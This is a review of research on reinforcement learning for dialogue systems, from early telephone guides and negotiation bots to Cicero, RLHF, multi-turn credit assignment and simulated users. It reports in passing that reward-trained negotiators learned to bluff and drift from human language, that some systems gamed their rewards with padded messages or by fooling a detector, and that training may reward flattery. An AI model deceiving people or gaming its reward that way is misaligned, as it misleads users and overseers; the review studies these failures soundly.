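RL made no clear difference on the ordinary picture game, where the people in the records already played almost as well as possible. It made a large difference when the agent was rewarded for something those people had not been trying to do. This agrees with the theory that RL helps most when the behavior in the records is far from the best policy.

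Imitation also contributed a good deal to ArCHer's best offline result. In that version, the writer is trained to copy recorded replies, with more weight on those with a high estimated advantage. When Zhou and colleagues trained the writer to maximize the critic's estimates without keeping it close to the recorded replies, the score fell to −20, the lowest possible.

ArCHer, learning from live games, needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. PPO discards its conversations after each update, while ArCHer's critic also learns from earlier ones. Filtered imitation learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

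Both papers report historical results, obtained mainly with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and with a program playing the other side. *LMRL Gym*, from the same period, has five text games and three dialogue tasks (Twenty Questions, guessing a city and selling a car), each with recorded data and a simulator. Some of its games test whether an algorithm can distinguish luck from skill. In the maze, for instance, the recorded players who started near the exit were far more likely to succeed. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier work, including this benchmark, had shown that filtered imitation often did as well as RL or better. Abdulhai and colleagues stress that they built the benchmark to compare algorithms, not to measure how well models talk to people. Levine, whose argument for RL came up earlier, co-authored all three papers.

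### Judging whole conversations

Many conversations have no natural score, but a judge can say which of two went better. Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), developed by Lang and colleagues, learns from such comparisons. The model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other. The value of a reply is the probability that the conversation it leads to will be preferred to a fresh conversation by the current model, minus a penalty for drift. A value model learns to predict this value at every turn, so individual replies get credit even though the judge sees only finished conversations.

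The opponent that the model has to beat improves as the model does. Lang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats on average, once the drift penalty is included. Standard RLHF gives each conversation a fixed score, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The main test of MTPO was a simulated lesson, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student and has to discover along the way how the student learns best, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, judged the results. It rated the better variant of MTPO above imitation of recorded lessons in 91.4% of comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters, and in 95.9% for one with 3 billion. These margins overstate the benefit of RL, because the recorded lessons came from a prompt that gave the teacher only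 a small chance of success, so the imitator was copying mostly poor teaching. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the preferences used to train MTPO.

The comparison with a model trained on ratings of single replies is more informative. MTPO beat that model in 72.3% of comparisons at the smaller size and 95.1% at the larger. In a separate car-selling task where the sale price was available as a reward, MTPO trained only on which of two sales went better did almost as well as RL trained on the price itself, averaging 57.1 against 58.4.

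### Two endings to the same conversation

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, assign credit without a value model. Their method, REFUEL, has the model talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From there it writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and carries each conversation through to the end. Everything before that turn is identical, so the difference between the two final scores is on average the difference in value between the two replies. The update fits the model so that

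$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx r(\tau) - r(\tau')$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, if one ending scores 0.7 and the other 0.5, the odds of the first reply relative to the second should rise by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 22%.

The two endings still differ partly by chance, so the model needs many such pairs. It also needs a conversation partner that developers can return to an earlier point. They can do this with a simulated user just by feeding it the first half of the transcript again, but not with a person, who has already heard the first reply.

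Gao and colleagues also address a mismatch between training and use in ordinary RLHF. Developers who apply single-turn methods to dialogue usually take recorded conversations and train only the last reply. The model then learns to continue conversations that another system began, but in use it has to continue its own. The same mismatch makes mistakes compound in a model trained by imitation.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each model's conversation to the untrained Llama 3 8B's, after each of five turns. REBEL is the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

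| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply, recorded histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last reply, own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, any reply, own conversations | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

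Training the 8-billion-parameter model on its own conversations made its first-turn replies somewhat worse and its later replies better. Giving credit to replies at every turn improved results slightly more. The trained model also outperformed one almost nine times its size on the fourth and fifth turns, though not on average. With 500 test prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single lead. Because the study had no imitation baseline, it offers evidence about how to do RL but doesn't show whether RL works better than imitation.

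### Strategy, wording and the listener's reaction

A reply can fail because it was the wrong thing to attempt, or because it was the right thing badly put. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, give the two separate credit. Their agent first chooses a strategy, such as making a concession, and then writes a message that carries it out. The critic estimates the value $V$ of the situation before either choice and the value $U$ once the agent has picked a strategy. If $Q$ is the value once the message is fixed too, the advantage splits in two:

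$$Q - V = \underbrace{(U - V)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{(Q - U)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The method rewinds the conversation, as REFUEL does. At selected turns it tries two strategies, each with two wordings, and plays all four versions through to the end. Suppose $V$ is 0.40, $U$ for a concession is 0.50, and the concession's two wordings lead to final scores of 0.70 and 0.40. The average score is 0.55, so the concession gets an advantage of 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. If the agent used the first wording, that wording gets an advantage of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

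The rewind restores the simulated listener's state as well as the text. This state consists of explicit beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. An attempt to persuade can change all of them, while a question or a friendly remark changes only the emotions. The critic receives this hidden state during training, but the agent never does.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, first by imitation and then with their method. They used a language model to judge the outcomes in 100 test scenarios for each task.

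| Task | After imitation | RL without split credit | RL without listener's state | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.605 | 0.624 |
| Asking for a donation | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.460 |
| Haggling over a price | 0.440 | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.491 |

The gains over imitation are modest. For donations, the gain is four more donors per hundred conversations. More strikingly, RL with a single shared value (second column) left the model worse than imitation did on all three tasks, so how a method assigns credit can determine whether RL helps at all. The listener's state contributed less than the split in credit did.

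*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the listener's reactions more directly. Its simulated user writes a private thought before each message. After a conversation ends, a coaching model takes the agent's reply, the user's thought and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent that is given the note then rates each token of the original reply. Training reinforces tokens more strongly if the note makes them more probable, so different parts of one reply can receive different credit. Adding this coaching to GRPO raised the average score across eight environments from 29.54 to 31.09, and it improved results with all nine simulated users that were not used in training.

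Once deployed, the agent sees neither the thoughts nor the notes, so it has to learn to anticipate users from what they say. A model generates the thoughts, although Phan and colleagues trained it partly on people's own accounts of why they wrote a message and what they thought of the answer. If the simulated thoughts differ from what real users think, the coaching will assign credit to the wrong words.

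## What did reward-trained dialogue systems achieve before today's assistants?

Researchers trained dialogue systems on reward long before neural language models could hold a conversation. In the first of these systems, people wrote every sentence and used RL only to select the next one.

### A telephone guide to New Jersey

NJFun was an experimental AT&T system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. Speech recognition was unreliable, and designers disagreed about how to cope with it. The system could open with "How may I help you?" or ask for one fact at a time, and it could check what it had heard or move on. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used reinforcement learning to make these choices in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*.

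They summarised the conversation so far in seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call, which gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them the system had two sensible options, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls while the system picked between the options at random. The reward for a call was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right three facts, and −1 otherwise. The researchers counted how often each option led from one state to another, then worked backwards from the rewards to calculate action-values, as in the technical-support example.

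The learned policy began with the open question, asked narrower ones if that failed, and mostly checked what it had heard when the recogniser's confidence was low. When 21 other employees made 124 calls to it, they completed 64% of their tasks, compared with 52% during training. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), although a measure that gave partial credit improved significantly. Callers' ratings of the system hardly changed. The gain came from each caller's third to sixth tasks, where completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two tasks it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be chance.

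A system that chooses at random is a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with five standard human designs by using training calls in which the random choices happened to match each policy. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67, while the averages for the five designs ranged from −0.6 to 0.27. The learned policy's lead over the best of the five, which always asked open questions and confirmed the answers, was not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the learned policy because the researchers had derived it from those same calls.

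### Keeping track of what the caller might want

NJFun kept one guess about each fact. Later systems kept a probability for every possibility, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Steve Young and colleagues reviewed this work in 2013. The probabilities are called a belief, $b$. After the system takes action $a$ and hears $o$, it updates them by

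$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to the caller having said Lambertville and 40% to Lawrenceville. It asks "Did you say Lambertville?", and the speech recogniser recognises "yes" and "no" correctly 90% of the time. If the result is "yes", the probability of Lambertville rises to 93%. If it is "no", the probability of Lawrenceville rises to 86%, so the system can suggest that town next. NJFun would have discarded its guess and asked for the place again.

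Using the same numbers, suppose the system receives a reward of 1 for the right town and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing Lambertville immediately gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking first leads to the right town 90% of the time, which gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, minus any penalty for the extra turn. Asking is therefore better whenever that penalty is below 0.6, and the designer doesn't need to reward clarifying questions separately.

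*A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (Chow, Tulepbergenov et al., 2022) describes earlier reward-trained systems in which the agent still chose among moves that designers had written by hand. This approach works for narrow tasks such as finding a winery, but not for open conversation.

### Two chatbots talking to each other

Neural networks trained on film subtitles could reply to anything, but they often replied "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any question. Two such chatbots talking to each other soon got stuck, repeating "See you later" indefinitely. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from a network trained on about 80 million subtitle exchanges and had two copies talk to each other for up to five turns. Each reply earned a weighted sum of three rewards:

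- Ease of answering (25%): the reply scored higher if an imitation model was unlikely to follow it with one of eight dull phrases.
- New information (25%): the reply lost points for resembling the same speaker's previous turn.
- Coherence (50%): the reply had to be probable given the preceding turns, and the preceding turn had to be probable given the reply.

Imitation models thus supplied the starting point and also the standard for coherence, which kept the replies grammatical and relevant.

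The comparison system had already learned to avoid generic replies, but not to plan ahead. Judges who read five-turn conversations preferred the RL system's in 72% of cases and the other system's in 12%. When they saw single replies, the split was 40% to 36%. This is consistent with RL improving the direction of conversations more than individual replies. The RL system's simulated conversations also lasted longer, 4.5 turns against 3.4, but its reward partly depended on avoiding dull phrases, and the researchers ended a conversation when one appeared. No human talked to the system in these tests.

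The RL system still fell into loops. In one, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age, and the repetition penalty did not apply because neither speaker asked the same question twice in a row. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rewards cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good. Other researchers soon tried to infer the reward from human dialogue instead.

### Deal or no deal

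In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied negotiation, where outcomes can be scored. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A network trained to imitate these people wrote fluent messages but conceded too easily.

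The researchers then used RL to improve the imitator, with a second copy of it as the opponent. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language, because the score did not require English and two agents that change together can earn points with any signals they both understand. Lewis and colleagues limited the drift by stopping the opponent from learning, so that the agent had to keep using language an imitator of people would respond to. They also followed every four RL updates with one update on human conversations.

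They also tried planning without RL. Before each message, the imitator drafted ten candidates, simulated five endings to the conversation for each and sent the candidate with the best average score. The table gives average points out of 10.

| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals reached with people | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
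| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues report that RL beat imitation in negotiations with people, but this holds only for completed deals. When failed talks count as zero, RL alone did worse than imitation, and the best agent was the imitation-trained one that planned. The RL agents had learned to repeat their demands, which worked on the imitation-trained agent, but people preferred to walk away with nothing.

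The agents that pursued points also learned to bluff. In one conversation, the agent with RL and planning asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as a concession and took the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this tactic.

### Learning from recorded chats

Offline RL needs no simulated opponent, but it can overestimate the value of sentences that don't appear in the recorded conversations. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. The rewards were based on how people had reacted, including the sentiment of their messages, how much they typed and how often they wrote "ha". The system also earned rewards for asking questions.

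One version maximised only the reward. It asked a question in every turn, filled every message to the 30-token limit and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Other versions also had a penalty for diverging from a pretrained imitation model, like the drift penalty in RLHF. They wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Ninety paid workers chatted with the systems and rated them on qualities such as fluency and empathy. The best penalised version scored a total of 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for the version without a penalty.

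Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the RL systems drew more positive reactions from people than the imitation model did, but that people did not rate the RL systems' conversations as any better. The researchers suspect that their rewards missed part of what makes a conversation good.

### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used RL only to train the choice of negotiating moves, not the wording. They collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over real listings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Their system turns each message into a simple move, such as "propose $150". The RL-trained network chooses the next move, and another component finds a suitable sentence from the human conversations and fills in the price.

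For comparison, they also trained networks that wrote their own words. When the reward was the agent's profit, three sentences made up 81.6% of the network's output. When the reward was fairness or the length of the conversation, three sentences made up all of it. People chatted with the agents trained for profit and rated how human they seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent that wrote its own words scored 1.7, the one that chose moves scored 2.8, and human partners scored 4.3.

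The strategy was still poor when the sentences stayed human. The profit-seeking agent that chose moves got its ideal price whenever it made a deal, but it made one in only 22% of chats with people. In training, an ideal price earned 1 and a failed chat −1, so its average reward in these chats was about 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. The same system trained only by imitation averaged about −0.11, because it made a deal in 84% of chats, at middling prices. Like Lewis and colleagues, He and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulated partner, which gave in after a few refusals, whereas people got annoyed. A system that combined moves learned by imitation with a hand-written rule to split the difference averaged about −0.08 and seemed more human than any of the RL agents.

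### Making knights smile

*I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a similar division of labour in a text-based fantasy game. The agent had to talk another character into doing something, such as smiling or picking up a weapon. In one version, a policy trained with RL chose one of 200 topics, and an imitation-trained network chose a fitting line from 111,000 that people had written while playing. In a successful example, a guard who wanted an archer to take a weapon said that the king kept his best ones in this room.

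This agent achieved its goal within three turns 56.1% of the time, compared with 41.4% for an imitator that knew the goal and 34.9% for an agent that said random things. When the researchers trained the agent on single turns and gave it three attempts, about half of the gain over the imitator remained, so only part of the gain came from learning to use several turns. When none of the agent's available topics could achieve the goal in one turn, it succeeded only 6.8% of the time. The partner was again a fixed imitation model, and no people took part.

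### Real users at last

*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for conversations about animals that Google tested with ordinary Google Assistant users. At each turn, separate programs proposed facts, sounds, quizzes and questions. An RL-trained manager chose among them, and another component combined the chosen pieces into a reply. The RL-trained manager learned from conversations conducted by an imitation-trained manager and rated by paid workers.

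*Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023) describes a live experiment that sent a random sample of users to the new RL dialogue manager and the rest to the existing one. Conversations with the RL manager were 30% longer. Explicit praise, such as "Thank you, Google", rose by 32%, and explicit complaints, such as "Shut up", fell by 18%. The RL manager ended 20% more of its turns with a question and changed the focus more often. Users also said "no" to its suggestions more often, but many kept talking about animals.

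This is the strongest evidence for RL among these early systems because it comes from real users and a comparison with an imitation-trained system already in service. The evidence is narrow, though, because longer chats are a reasonable goal for an animal guide but a poor one for technical support, and few users gave explicit feedback.

Chow and colleagues, also at Google, extended the method to text written by language models. Several specialised models each draft a reply, such as a cheerful one or a question, and a manager trained by RL picks one. In tests with a simulated user, the user's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.12 with the best manager, −0.05 with the underlying language model, and −0.26 with an older method that applied RL to every word. Results varied widely between conversations, so the improvement over the language model is uncertain.

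### Cicero

In November 2022, Meta published Cicero, which combined planning with a much more capable language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players usually need allies to win, so they negotiate in private before each turn. They then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Cicero first used a model that imitated human players to predict everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. A planning algorithm then looked for better moves, with a penalty for straying from what people would do. The resulting policy has the same form as the one Korbak and colleagues derived for RLHF, with the model of human play as the prior. Cicero learned to estimate the value of each move by RL, in games against itself. An agent that practises only against copies of itself can learn to expect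 behaviour that people don't show. The penalty dealt with this problem, which had made the earlier negotiators fail.

Cicero converted its plan into an intention, which consisted of its own planned moves and the desired moves for the other player. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on messages from about 40,000 human games, turned this intention into a message. Other models filtered out messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's position. RL shaped Cicero's intentions, but the language model learned to write only by imitation.

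Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Unlike the agents that bargained over hats and used televisions, it did well with people who could refuse its offers. But Meta entered only the complete system, so the results cannot show how much of this success came from RL, from planning, or from a language model that was good at imitating Diplomacy players.

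## Does reinforcement learning make assistants better conversation partners?

Sellers, hagglers and Diplomacy players gain when the other side concedes. An assistant is meant to help the user, so its reward should be high only if the user gets what they wanted. The assistant first has to find out what the user wants, because opening messages often leave out many important details.

### What human feedback added to imitation

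The best-known early evidence comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained first by imitation and then by RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters preferred it to GPT-3, the text predictor it started from, in about 85% of comparisons between models of the same size. Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Imitation alone produced part of the improvement, and RLHF added to it. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

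These ratings are for single replies, and rewarding only the next reply tends to discourage clarifying questions. Suppose someone asks for a personal statement without mentioning that it is for a nursing course. A rater might give a generic draft 5 out of 10 and the question "What are you applying for?" only 3, because the person still has no statement. But the draft written after the person answers might get 9. The question therefore earns more than the generic draft only if the reward is based on the end result. If the first message had mentioned nursing, the question would have wasted a turn, so the system also has to learn when to ask.

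*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) tested preference labels that compare two replies by what happens after the user's next turn. On question-answering tasks with simulated users, models trained on these labels did better than models trained on ordinary preferences between single replies. Models trained on the new labels could also learn to judge when a clarifying question was worth asking.

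### Practice with invented people

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, trained an agent to plan further ahead without using any recorded conversations. Given a description of the task, a language model invents conversations between an agent and people with hidden traits, such as a traveller's tastes, that affect how they behave and what would help them. The model then revises the conversations to include instructive examples, and offline RL trains an agent on the result.

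The invented agent has to gather information in some of these conversations, but not necessarily at the best moments, because offline RL can combine good moves from different conversations, as it did with the two technical-support experts. The weakness is that the trained agent learns how people respond entirely from a language model's simulations of them.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant by simulating how the conversation might continue after each reply and scoring the reply on where the conversation leads. In its human study, 201 people worked with an AI writing assistant and rated the experience after every three exchanges, from 1 (the assistant consistently failed to understand) to 10 (its help was insightful and exceeded expectations). The training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

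Both methods train on simulated people because training on real people would take too much money and time. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 conversations for one training run. They paid each participant in their human study $10 for about 40 minutes. At that rate, training one assistant on real people would cost about $1 million and take nearly 67,000 hours of participants' time.

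Money would not solve the whole problem, because GRPO requires several conversations from the same starting point (five in Suh and colleagues' case), and only a simulator can start afresh each time.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of one assistant, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, and changed only the simulator between runs.

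All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was the model prompted to role-play a user. The second also role-played a user but opened with a real person's first message. The third did the same while playing various characters, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the last, the researchers fine-tuned the model on users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that it learned to predict the person's messages rather than the assistant's.

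Each simulator received a short summary of what the user was trying to achieve. The assistant saw only the messages, not the summary. After at most five exchanges, two judge models read the summary and the conversation and scored how well the assistant had helped, from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of their scores.

An assistant can learn to please particular judges, so the researchers used three models as judges on WildBench, their main benchmark. It contains 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the last reply. The assistant writes that reply, and the judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

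In the human study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At every turn they chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the starting one, with ties counted as half a win. The last row shows an assistant trained by writing single replies to real transcripts, without a simulator.

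| Training partner | Requirements met on WildBench | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player, real first message, characters | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
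| Real transcripts, one reply at a time | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

People showed no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the simple role-player (95% confidence interval: 46.5% to 54.9%). They did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (54.3% to 61.8%), which also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the role-player's assistant. Participants often called the simulator-trained assistant personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long.

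Training with the role-player raised the assistant's scores from the judge models, but people in the human study did not see an improvement. When the assistant talked with the role-player, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the starting assistant and 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator.

Enlarging the role-playing model from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain, perhaps because a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator by the same amount, however, raised its assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%.

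The benefit also depended on the task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-player, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Training with the fine-tuned simulator also did not significantly improve numerical accuracy, the correctness of code or adherence to a requested length and format. It seems to have changed how the assistant interacted with people more than how well it solved problems.

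The last row of the table weakens the case for training on whole conversations. On WildBench, the assistant trained on single replies won 49.3% of direct comparisons with the best multi-turn assistant, which is a tie. WildBench favours single-reply training because it tests one reply to a fixed transcript, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a good question earlier in the conversation. With five different simulated users, the multi-turn assistant scored only 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. No human raters compared the two assistants.

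The developer had already fine-tuned the starting assistant, and none of the copies received further imitation training, so the experiment cannot show whether imitating good conversations would have worked as well as RL. The human study covered only writing and used a model far smaller than the assistants most people use. The study's format may also have penalised clarifying questions, because a participant choosing between a question and a finished draft may well take the draft, and the conversation then continues without the question.

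This may help to explain why *CollabLLM* found a benefit with people while Suh and colleagues found none from their role-player, even though its prompt came from *CollabLLM*. *CollabLLM*'s participants rated several exchanges at a time with one assistant, so an early question had time to prove useful. During training, *CollabLLM* also scores each reply by its simulated consequences, whereas Suh and colleagues gave one score to the whole conversation. Settling the matter would require a human study that includes both methods.

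### How simulated users differ from real ones

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected 1,000 real conversations in which people worked on one task for at least four turns, then had simulated users attempt the same tasks. The next table shows averages for some of the simulators. The last two columns measure how much a simulator's pattern of behaviour differed from that of real users, where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap. UserLM is a model fine-tuned on WildChat users, and the others are ordinary assistants prompted to act as users.

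| User | Words written per conversation | Distance in feedback given | Distance in personal details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted simulators praised the chatbot much more than people did, volunteered more about themselves and mostly made fewer writing mistakes. Giving GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, made its disclosures even less realistic. UserLM came closest to real people overall, although it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. In conversations about job applications, it still failed to mention the past clients and co-workers that real applicants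 bring up.

These habits make an assistant's work easier. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. It succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading commercial models. Two smaller pretrained models had the opposite effect, lowering its success rate by about 15 points. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the agent works with real ones.

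Over-helpful user simulators are also poor training for asking questions, because they leave the assistant less to find out. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that real users reveal 56% of what they want in their first message, while two assistants prompted to play users revealed 70% to 77%.

### Training a better simulator

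Fine-tuned simulators sound more like people, but they stray from the task. Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of what the user was supposed to want, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as the simulator copying out its instructions, and is classified as human by at least one of three automatic detectors. The best earlier simulator, fine-tuned by Suh and colleagues, produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt. Real conversations pass 80.2% of the time.

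Gul and colleagues therefore applied RL to the simulator itself, rewarding it for staying on task and for fooling a detector trained to spot simulated users. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Retraining the detector every 25 steps prevented this. Of the finished simulator's conversations, 46.2% were valid.

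A more human-sounding simulator does not automatically train a better assistant. Suh and colleagues compared several measures of realism with the quality of the resulting assistants. Similarity in meaning to real messages and ending conversations at the right time roughly tracked that quality, but word length and capitalisation did not.

MIMESIS, the simulator that supplied the private thoughts for Phan and colleagues' coaching method, has passed part of this harder test. They fine-tuned it on human conversations, then used RL to teach it 13 habits of real users, such as not stating their criteria, changing their requirements mid-conversation and not answering clarifying questions. Without the coaching, agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 across eight environments, against 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine simulated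 users that neither group had trained with, but the comparison included no human users.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a user simulator that also provides the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. Real users rarely state such assessments, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from WildChat conversations. According to Gemini, people criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in 1%.

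On 909 conversations that people had rated, the smallest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model from the same family that was only prompted. This is an improvement, but the simulator's ratings still match people's only loosely.

Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench. Before training, it met 28.8% of the requirements. Training with the new simulator's own ratings raised this to 41.4%. Training with a separate judge gave about the same result (41.1%) but took more than twice the computation.

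The choice of simulator mattered less here than in Suh and colleagues' work. A separate judge gave the assistant a score of 39.8% when it was trained with a prompted simulator and 40.6% when the simulator was fine-tuned on users' messages. When Suh and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the corresponding scores were 37.8% and 42.9%. The two groups used different simulators and judges, so it is still uncertain how much a more realistic simulator helps.

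### Emotional support

Emotional support has no reliable score to train on. *RLVER* (2025) derives one from a simulated user, which reports its emotional state as a number during the conversation. Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of empathy, from 13.3 to 79.2, which is level with leading commercial models. The model largely kept its ability to reason.

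*RLVER* calls these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator produces them consistently, but that doesn't establish that a person would feel better. The benchmark also relies on the same kind of simulated user as the training, and Suh and colleagues' role-play training looked so successful under that same setup. The result shows that RL can teach a small model to satisfy this simulator, but not whether people would feel understood or merely flattered.

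### Service on a budget

A company's service agent has to help the customer without giving away too much. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, studied disputes over food deliveries, in which the agent can apologise, explain or offer a voucher. They wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. Before normalisation, the reward for each turn is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{conduct}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{voucher}]$$

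The first term is the customer's satisfaction at the end, and the second is a judge model's score for following service principles such as empathy and compliance with company rules. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ if the agent offers a voucher on that turn. Training raises $\lambda$ when the agent gives out too many vouchers and lowers it when the agent is under budget, so offering a voucher is worthwhile only when it improves the rest of the reward by more than $\lambda$.

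The table gives results for the harder of two groups of simulated customers, the one with more uncooperative customers. Every model listed except GPT-4.1 is a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| Before training | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| RL | 3.05 | 27.5% |

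Imitation made the agent somewhat better liked but more generous, as one would expect if the human agents in the records often gave in early. Copying sellers who accept $400 leads to the same problem. The RL agent pleased customers more while giving away less.

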